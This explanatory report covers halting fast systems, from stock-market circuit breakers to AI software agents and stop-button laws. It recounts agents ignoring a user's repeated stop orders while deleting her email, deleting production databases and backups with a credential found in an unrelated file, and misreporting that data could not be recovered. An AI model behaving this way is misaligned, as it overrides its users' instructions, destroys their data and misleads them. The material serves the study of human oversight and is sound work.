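
For the whole market, the MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. On March 16, its decline reached 12.18%, short of 13%. After each of the four halts, the index fell well past 7%, which the group took as a sign that the threshold did not determine the price.

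That last argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt, not after it. Three of the four halts are also poor tests of the effect. Futures prices had fallen by their 5% overnight limit before share trading began, and on March 16 the halt came one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush. March 18 was the only day when traders could watch the index approach the threshold over a couple of hours. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster near the threshold, but *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

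China is the critics' best-known example. After steep falls in 2015, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. Within four trading days, the market reached both levels twice and lost more than 10% of its value. The authorities suspended the breaker on January 8.

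The design gave investors a strong reason to rush to sell. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The United States had a similar problem in October 1997, when the first halt came at a fall of about 4.5% and the second, at about 7%, closed the market for the day. In the current U.S. rule, the first two levels are six points apart and only a 20% fall ends the day. China's failure is therefore a stronger argument against its thresholds than against market-wide breakers in general. It also does not show how much of the fall the breaker caused, since nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without it.

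In 2016 a committee advising the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first U.S. level from 7% to 10%. One of its members later joined the MWCB Working Group and, after seeing the data from March 2020, agreed that the change was unnecessary.

### Price moves too fast for people

High-frequency trading can speed up a price move by a few milliseconds, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. A person cannot respond to a change that lasts less than about a fifth of a second, and existing circuit breakers catch only some of these changes.

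Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $25. If it drops to $24 and recovers within 200 milliseconds, it stays inside its price limits and triggers no response. If a burst of orders would take it to $20, the limits immediately block trades below $23.75. The stock may enter a limit state, but trading doesn't pause if buyers return within 15 seconds. The price limit therefore works at any speed, but a spike this short doesn't trigger the five-minute pause. The market-wide rule is even slower because it uses an index value that updates once a second.

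CME's software can react to smaller moves because it checks what further sales a trade would set off. A 4% drop in a single stock is within the 5% limit but can trigger investors' stop-loss orders. Those investors sell at the low price and do not get their shares back when the price recovers a moment later.

Narrower limits would catch more of these spikes, but they would also interrupt trading when prices move quickly for good reasons. Kirilenko and colleagues think even events like the flash crash probably do little lasting damage to the market's main functions, though they shake some investors' confidence. They favour short automatic pauses when sell orders far outnumber buy orders, or the reverse, followed by an auction to restart trading. Such a rule could pause trading before the price moves far.

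### What a pause needs

An automatic pause needs a trigger that a computer can measure before the harm is done. Markets use price, though even price can be unreliable. On March 16, 2020, most S&P 500 stocks had not completed their opening auctions when a fall in the index triggered the halt. The MWCB Working Group still advised against delaying the rule until more stocks had opened.

For a pause to work, all orders must also pass through a place where it can stop them. CME could pause the E-mini with one piece of software because all trading in the contract was on its system. Shares trade on many exchanges. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed trading in some stocks under its own rule, but orders could go to other exchanges instead. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people thought this had made the falls worse, while others thought it had attracted buyers.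 The exchanges have since applied single-stock pauses everywhere at the same time. In March 2020 the halts still didn't reach every market instantly, and the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

Finally, being stopped has to be less harmful than carrying on. During a short halt, investors keep their shares and can withdraw their orders, so most of them lose little by waiting. When individual firms paused their own trading in 2010, each protected itself from trading on bad data, but together they removed the buyers that everyone else needed.

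A long halt can also hurt investors who urgently need cash, and it makes it harder to tell what shares are worth. Since October 2020, CME has tried to reduce that uncertainty by reopening its stock index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute market-wide halt, which gives traders five minutes of futures prices before the stock exchanges can reopen.

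## Software agents that act faster than their users

An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers. Software agents send commands to email services, databases and file systems, which usually carry them out immediately, and often only the user can stop those commands. The user may be in another room or have several agents running.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. It ran on a Mac mini, and she followed it by chat from her phone. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and to take no action until she told it to, but it began deleting email.

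The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, in different words each time, but it kept issuing commands. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue then ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

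The screenshots show times only to the minute, so between two and four minutes passed from her question to her last order. The override took longer than that, because she still had to reach the computer. After asking her question, she decided within two minutes that the agent had to stop, and she spent the rest of the time trying to find a control that worked.

All of this is one user's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to Yue and is based on a single press article. It is unclear how many emails she lost or whether she could restore them.

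### How the agent lost the instruction

An AI model works from its context, a text that contains the user's instructions, the commands run so far and their results. The context has a maximum length. When a long task fills it, the program running the model condenses the older part into a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it.

Yue wrote that this had happened to her instruction to wait. The same setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Tests on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem unless they filled the context.

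A human was nominally in the loop because the agent was supposed to wait for approval, but only an instruction in its context held it back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 28 of them, context compaction had removed an instruction, and in 38 the agent ignored an instruction that it had received. A better model might follow instructions more reliably, but it cannot follow one that compaction has removed.

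A limit still holds after compaction if other software enforces it. If OpenClaw had been allowed to read the inbox but not change it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose building whole applications this way, with separate software that enforces permissions and approval steps so that safety does not depend on the agent limiting its own actions. This makes more work for the user, who has to set the permissions in advance and change them when the agent should start deleting messages.

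### Stop as a message and stop as a command

OpenClaw had a stop command that worked by chat. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the code recognized "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, and within days the developers added all three of her orders to the list, according to OpenClaw's release notes (2026).

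| Time | Yue's message | Stop command before the change? | Stop command after the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

If Yue's version had the same list, the single word "stop" would probably have ended the run at 6:01, but she had no way of knowing which words would work.

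The program handles a stop command itself and ends the run without calling the model. It passes any other message to the model as text. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains that, by default, such a message now reaches the model the next time the program calls it, and that other settings hold the message until the run is over. The model must interpret the message correctly and act on it, so an order to stop sent this way is no more reliable than the original order to wait.

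Ending the program on the computer is more certain, because nothing is left to issue the next command. But it requires access to the computer, which is why Yue had to run. The how-to site AllThings.How warns users not to confuse "/stop", which ends the agent's current session, with the separate command that shuts down the OpenClaw program. The program ignores "/stop" from anyone not on its list of permitted senders.

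The longer list still misses some requests to stop, such as "Stop deleting my email". Looser matching would catch that message but might also end a run when a user writes "don't stop until you finish". OpenClaw's browser control panel has a stop button, which avoids the problem of wording.

### Databases deleted in seconds

Yue had minutes to respond. A faster case occurred on April 24, 2026, when an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

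The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. To do so, it used an access token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. One command deleted the volume and the backups stored on it.

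Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken less than ten seconds. Nobody could have stopped it once it had begun, so limiting the damage depended on whether Railway could reverse it. Thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

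Tom's Hardware confirms that Railway eventually recovered the data, but the customers had already gone a day without their bookings.

In another case, the owner was watching. On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent worked with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and uses a "state file" to record which ones exist.

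That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to create systems he already had. He noticed the long list of new systems, asked why there were so many and cancelled the command. This first override came late enough that he had some duplicates to remove, but the delay did no lasting harm.

While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old state file across. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. He thought that sounded logical and let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of his course platform. About an hour after he had started the deployment, the command deleted those systems, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups.

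Grigorev had read the announcement, had time to object and had already shown that he could stop the agent, but he did not know which file the command would use. An approval prompt would probably not have helped, since he had considered the command and found it reasonable. AWS found a copy that he could not see in his own account and restored it after 24 hours.

Even an agent's advice about recovery can be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

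### How often the damage is permanent

Of the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection with a known outcome, 40% describe a loss that nobody could fully reverse. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. People rarely post about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all agent errors than of these reports.

In the reports that show whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users saw it immediately, 10% saw it later, and the rest remained unaware of it. Much of the harm was still permanent, because the agent had already acted by the time there was anything to notice. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the computer interpreted "~" as the user's home directory, and one short command deleted the whole directory.

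### How closely people check

Asking for approval before each action should prevent such losses if users examine what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

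Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Few interruptions seem to concern danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous commands users would catch.

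Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The prompt was only text, so approving it did no damage.

| | Dangerous commands refused |
| --- | --- |
| All testers | 13.6% |
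| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Automated check on the same commands | 89% |

The decline within sessions fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and monitored automation less closely when they were busy. Citigroup's trader similarly dismissed hundreds of warnings unread.

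The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Grigorev or Crane. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also used the results to justify replacing most approvals with the automated check. But people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts in normal use, which gives no sign that they are much stricter than the testers. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure alone how many approvals were careless.

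The results also suggest that a person adds little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. A system that required approval from both would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%, but it would have prompted the user for every action. Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through.

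Anthropic's data from real sessions show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends, which could explain some of the difference.

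The information in an approval prompt also matters. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on one line. Even an expert may be unable to judge its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary command to build a program runs a hidden script that reads the user's passwords for other computers.

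### One person and twenty agents

Reviewing gets harder when one person runs several agents. Suppose each agent works for a time w, then waits while the person spends a time r reviewing it. At best, the person can keep this many agents busy:

n = (w + r) / r

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The agent in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* took 5.8 seconds to issue one click. The review times in the table are assumptions.

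| Time per review | Agents one person can keep busy, reviewing each 45-second turn | Agents one person can keep busy, reviewing each 5.8-second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 10 | 2.2 |
| 15 seconds | 4 | 1.4 |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With 20 agents and 15 seconds per review, the person needs five minutes to check them all. Each agent works for 45 seconds of those five minutes and is idle for the rest, or 85% of the time. That gives the person a strong reason to review faster or turn approvals off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly argues that software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than trust.

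If the agents do not wait for approval, the person is on the loop, and the agents keep acting while unwatched. Twenty agents that each act every 5.8 seconds together perform 3.4 actions a second. Someone who watches each agent for 15 seconds in turn leaves it unwatched for 4 minutes and 45 seconds, during which it performs about 49 actions. A deletion that takes nine seconds, as at PocketOS, has only an 8% chance of overlapping with the time when the person is watching that agent. Even then, the person would have to notice the deletion, decide to intervene and stop it before the nine seconds were over.

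One risk of running many agents together is that oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene", according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues.

### Asking only about irreversible acts

A person can supervise more agents by reviewing fewer actions. Claude classified a sample of almost a million actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and only 0.8% of these appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The share will differ between jobs.

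The twenty agents together perform about 12,400 actions an hour. At 15 seconds each, reviewing all of them would take 52 hours, while reviewing only the 0.8% would take about 25 minutes. But that 0.8% is still 99 prompts an hour, so the reviewer would have seen 50 within about half an hour. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only one in twenty dangerous commands.

Prompts can be rarer than that in ordinary office tasks. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents that asked only before consequential acts averaged 0.75 prompts per task and completed all 97 harmless test tasks. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the test did not measure how carefully people would read them. The paper warns that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

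Picking out the important commands is difficult because many different commands can have the same effect. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files may let through a line of Python that deletes them. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which filters failed because they checked a command's wording and not its effect. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a web request, which a filter for file deletions would not have blocked.

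The automated check in Claude Code tries to judge the effects of actions. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This limit matters because blocking one action does not stop the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, users who objected to an action's purpose, and not just to the particular command, can experience the search for an alternative as overreach.

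### Delaying and undoing

Railway's web dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, during which a customer could cancel them, but PocketOS's agent used a command that went through an older route, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to that route, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also had to delay the deletion of backups, because the agent's command had removed them from the customer's view.

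For PocketOS, this delay would have extended the time to harm from nine seconds to two days, and Crane needed ten minutes. However, the host must store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who needs to erase something sensitive immediately must wait. The delay also helps only those who notice the deletion within 48 hours.

On a user's own computer, the file system can keep an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS, which also saves the state after each command so the agent can return to an earlier one. Agents found and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

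The drawback is that the user must review the changes at the end, and a user who accepts everything unread gets little protection. A local file system also cannot undo changes made elsewhere, so it could not have restored PocketOS's database, which was on Railway's servers. Of the harmful operations in the 290 reports, 17% were leaks of secrets, which cannot be undone once someone has read the secret.

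Separate backups work for remote systems if the agent cannot delete them and somebody has tested them. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night a program spends 20 to 30 minutes building a new database from the latest backup, then checks that it can read the data. He pays for the extra storage, and the AWS support plan that got his data back adds about 10% to his bill. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, so he has given up some of the time they saved him.

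### Caps and expiry times

A rate limit might have helped Yue. If her email service had allowed ten deletions a minute, the agent could have deleted only about 40 emails in four minutes. But the same limit would make deliberately clearing 3,000 emails take five hours. A rate limit would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, because a single deletion caused it.

Spending limits work the same way for purchases. If a payment provider caps an agent's total spending at $200, the user can lose no more than $200, even if they do not check until the next morning. The cap also blocks a legitimate $250 purchase. It has to apply to the total, like the exposure limits that exchanges considered for brokers, because an agent can make many small payments.

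Permissions can also work much like a watchdog, expiring unless the user renews them. Coding agents such as Copilot CLI and Codex already distinguish approval for a single action from approval for a session or longer. The disadvantage of expiry is that an overnight job may stop until someone is awake to renew the permission.

The token that PocketOS's agent found had been valid for a long time, but a one-hour expiry might not have helped, because the agent needed the token for only nine seconds. A token restricted to the test environment would have offered better protection. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer such restrictions. Railway says it did, but that its setup process did not make the choice clear.

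### Stopping every agent at once

An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of a task. If a stop command reaches only the first agent, the sub-agents keep running. In OpenClaw, each sub-agent runs in its own session, and the user can end them one at a time or all together. The "/stop" command also ends any sub-agents started by the current run and deletes queued messages.

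Stopping the agent does not necessarily end programs it has started in the background. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, the user must ask the agent to end them, so stopping them again depends on the model. A user who does not know about a background program may also believe that everything has stopped.

Stopping all the agents can also interrupt unfinished work. One agent may have moved half of a set of files, and another may be holding results it has not yet saved. Before restarting them, the user has to work out what each one had finished. This is another reason to save the state after each step, because a user who can return to a known state loses less work by stopping early.

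Another limit is that an organisation can stop only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation runs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents deal with each other. In the first, the organisation can shut everything down. In the second, a company whose agent has ordered the wrong parts can stop the agent within seconds, but it has to ask the supplier to cancel the order.

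## Laws that require a way to stop

Whether a person can stop a software agent in time depends mostly on the design of the agent and the services it uses. The European Union's AI Act will soon require some AI systems to have a way to be stopped, but it doesn't set how quickly the stop must work.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover. It is also high-risk if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

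The European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't specify where the button must be, how soon the system must halt, or what makes a state safe.

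The word "effectively" can reasonably be read as implying a time limit, since nobody is effectively overseeing a system that does its damage before anyone can press the button. But this reading leaves each provider to work out how much time is enough, and most providers assess their own compliance.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

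### When the duty begins

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing safety laws, partly because the technical standards were late.

A provider that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying with the duty until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, the exemption could last years if the design stays fixed, but an agent whose makers redesign it often may soon lose it.

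The European Union removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent ones to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Machinery standards already describe a stop more precisely than Article 14 does. According to *The Law of Stop*, one standard calls for an emergency stop that takes a single human action and overrides all other functions. Another distinguishes cutting the power immediately from slowing the machine under control first.

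### Deadlines in days

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that would turn the AI Act's general duties into detailed requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* gives their expected date as the last quarter of 2026. The standards may not set a response time either, since the one on accuracy describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but a national guideline cannot add a binding deadline to an EU law.

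AI laws do contain deadlines, but mostly for reporting or correcting a problem after it has happened. *The Law of Stop* gives these examples:

| Law | Duty | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Let a person stop the system | None stated |
| EU AI Act, other articles | Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, other articles | Correct, withdraw or recall a system after an authority finds that it breaks the rules | At most 15 working days |
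| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Revoke the licence of a company that has removed a system's ability to label AI content | 96 hours |

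The shortest deadline is 24 hours, 7,200 times as long as the 12-second override in the earlier example of a user watching an agent. Deadlines like these can keep a harmful system from running for another month, but they do not help anyone stop an action already under way.

### Who may order a stop

*The Law of Stop* argues that a law needs to do much more than require a stop button. Article 14 requires providers to build one, and another article requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article specifies who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what happens if the halt comes too late or was unnecessary.

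These gaps can delay an override. Employees who are unsure whether they are allowed to stop a system have to find someone who knows, and those who fear punishment for a needless stop may wait for more evidence. California addressed this problem in its oil refineries after a 2012 fire. Refinery employers must let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

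A software agent is harder to shut down than a refinery unit because one company may run the model, another may run the program that carries out its commands, and a third may run the servers. Stopping one part may leave the others running. Under the AI Act, a deployer that finds a risk must suspend its own use of the system and notify others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped everywhere.

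Few other laws go further. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty AI laws, standards and company policies and finds a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system that is already running. The Korean law settles some points that Article 14 leaves open. The head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But no agency is responsible for preparing for such an order, so it might come too late in an emergency. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

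The paper also examines 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Two language models classified each one, and the author settled contested cases. In 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical control that worked in real time. The rest came from institutions, such as a company that withdrew its product or a court that banned its use.

In 632 of the incidents without a stop, one would have been possible, but something was missing:

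| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 |
| Incidents with physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Incidents with highly autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

The database collects harms, so it leaves out many stops that prevented harm. The author also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, which raises the number of legal gaps. The figures for autonomous systems come from only 35 incidents, more than half of which involved vehicles or robots. Even so, they suggest that clearer authority to stop a system would help most with slow harms, such as a biased scoring system that courts use for years. When a robot is about to hit someone, people usually lack a control that works in time.

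### Stopping first and calling a person afterwards

People may not press a stop button even when it works and they are clearly allowed to use it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign caused the faster response.

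Trained professionals also hesitate. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but *The Law of Stop* cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

Such hesitation supports the paper's case for machines that sometimes stop themselves first and call a person afterwards. Chemical plants already work partly this way. When a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a safe state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect, much as a watchdog stops a robot. Staff then have time to find the cause and decide whether to restart.

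An automatic stop can fail too. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut down the plant.

Under Article 14, a provider could add an automatic stop but would still have to let a person intervene. The greater weakness is that a provider might install a button without an automatic stop and claim to comply, even if no one could press the button in time.

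*The Law of Stop* proposes that physical equipment controlled by an agent must have a marked manual control that anyone present could use without an account. A child alone with an overheating smart oven could then turn it off. The law would also require a delay before some irreversible actions take effect, much as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours. The delay would apply only where the possible harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

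### Why a kill switch may fail

*Regulating AI Agents* expresses more doubt that the stop itself will work. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger, so someone has to foresee the dangerous event and specify it, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

The argument about triggers is strong against a list of forbidden events but weaker against general limits. The software that paused trading during the 2010 flash crash worked without identifying why prices were falling, and a spending cap works whatever the agent is buying. These limits depend on a number that tracks the harm, but no such number distinguishes a helpful email from one that reveals a client's secrets.

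A person can press a stop button without a predefined trigger, but they have to understand what the agent is doing. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for assuming that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. The objection to rollbacks is the hardest to answer, because no button or backup can undo the leak of a secret. Any protection has to come before the agent sends it out.

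Many agents may also fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. An assistant that tidies an inbox or maintains a company's database would probably not count as high-risk, so the article would not have helped Summer Yue or PocketOS. The boundary is also unclear, and experts who examined 106 uses of AI could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

Even for high-risk systems, the paper finds a gap between the duty to design oversight and the duty to carry it out. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if a risk appears, but has no clear duty to put all of the provider's measures into practice.

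### Human judgment over the use of force

US military policy has the same problem, with higher stakes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, objects that the policy provides no mechanism for this. If a system acts by default while a person watches, any action it finishes before that person can intervene "was, in practice, taken without authority", and the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision they did not make.

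One reply is that people exercise judgment when they set limits in advance. Suppose a commander allows a defensive system to fire only at incoming missiles, in one area, for the next hour. The commander has made a decision about those shots, even though each happens too quickly for anyone to review. The directive requires judgment over the use of force, which need not mean approving every shot separately.

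Oktenli's own remedy partly accepts this. It would build the commander's authority into the system beforehand, as a check outside the AI model, so that an enemy could not bypass it by manipulating the model. The system could collect sensor data by itself, but a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's approval, and the system would abort if approval did not come within a fixed time.

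The remaining disagreement is about how well limits set in advance fit the conditions when the weapon acts. A commander who sets limits at noon cannot know that a civilian aircraft will enter the area at 12:40. The limits cover that case only if the weapon can recognise the aircraft and hold fire. Oktenli adds that steps that each look harmless can together lead to serious harm, so checking every action separately is not enough.

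Waiting for approval suits a planned strike, where a delay usually does little harm. But a missile defence that aborts when nobody answers lets the missile through, so the commander has to exercise judgment almost entirely through limits set in advance.

### Blame without control

The researchers Elish and Hwang use the term "liability sponge" for a supervisor who takes the blame without having control. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose work *The Law of Stop* discusses, warn that this gives designers a reason to keep a human in place even if that human cannot intervene effectively.

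Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves open who is responsible when a stop comes too late. A deployer could argue that it assigned a trained overseer with a working stop button, and the overseer could argue that nobody would have had time to press it. A court could test both claims by comparing the time needed for an override with the time available before the harm. If even an attentive overseer would have been too late, the fault lies with whoever relied on human oversight. If an attentive person could have acted in time, as the NTSB concluded about the Tempe driver, the overseer and the company may share the fault.

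There are still good reasons to keep a person involved. Crootof and her co-authors list several roles besides correcting the machine's errors, such as keeping a service running when the machine fails, justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and being accountable for the outcome. Many of these roles do not require fast reactions. A rejected job applicant, for example, can wait a day for an explanation. A person may also notice a kind of harm that nobody thought to include in an automatic trigger.

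They advise lawmakers to decide what purpose a human overseer will serve before requiring one. An overseer who must prevent accidents needs time and a working control, while one who must explain decisions needs good records and the authority to change the outcome. Otherwise, the law may add a person who can do neither. They also warn that pairing a human with a machine can combine the weaknesses of both.

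### The same rule at two speeds

Suppose Article 14 applies to two systems, each with a stop button. One controls switches in an electricity network and issues 100 commands a second. The other screens 10,000 job applications over eight hours and sends rejections as it goes. The table shows how many actions each system completes before it stops if the override takes 12 seconds, or if the overseer checks only once an hour.

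| | Network controller | Hiring agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per action | 10 milliseconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Actions during a 12-second override | 1,200 | About 4 |
| Actions in an hour without a check | 360,000 | 1,250 |

If five wrong commands can black out a district, the network controller can do it in 50 milliseconds. The button may keep the blackout from spreading, but it cannot prevent it. Effective oversight would need automatic limits on what the controller can switch off, much like those the market access rule requires for brokers' orders. It would also need a fallback state that keeps the electricity flowing, since halting the controller abruptly could cause a blackout too. A person could then decide whether to restart the controller.

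The stop button works well for the hiring agent if someone is watching. If the overseer checks once an hour, up to 1,250 applicants may receive a wrong decision before the overseer can press it, and a faster button would barely change that number. Holding the rejections until the end of the day and having a person review a sample before they go out would leave time to correct all the wrong ones.

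A single time limit would not suit both systems. Ten seconds would be far too long for the network controller and shorter than necessary for a hiring agent that holds its rejections until evening. The UN vehicle rules can normally give drivers ten seconds because they cover one kind of machine on one kind of road. A general law could instead require each provider to measure how long an override takes, including for slow overseers, and to estimate how soon the system could do irreversible harm. If an override would come too late, the provider would have to add an automatic limit or a delay.
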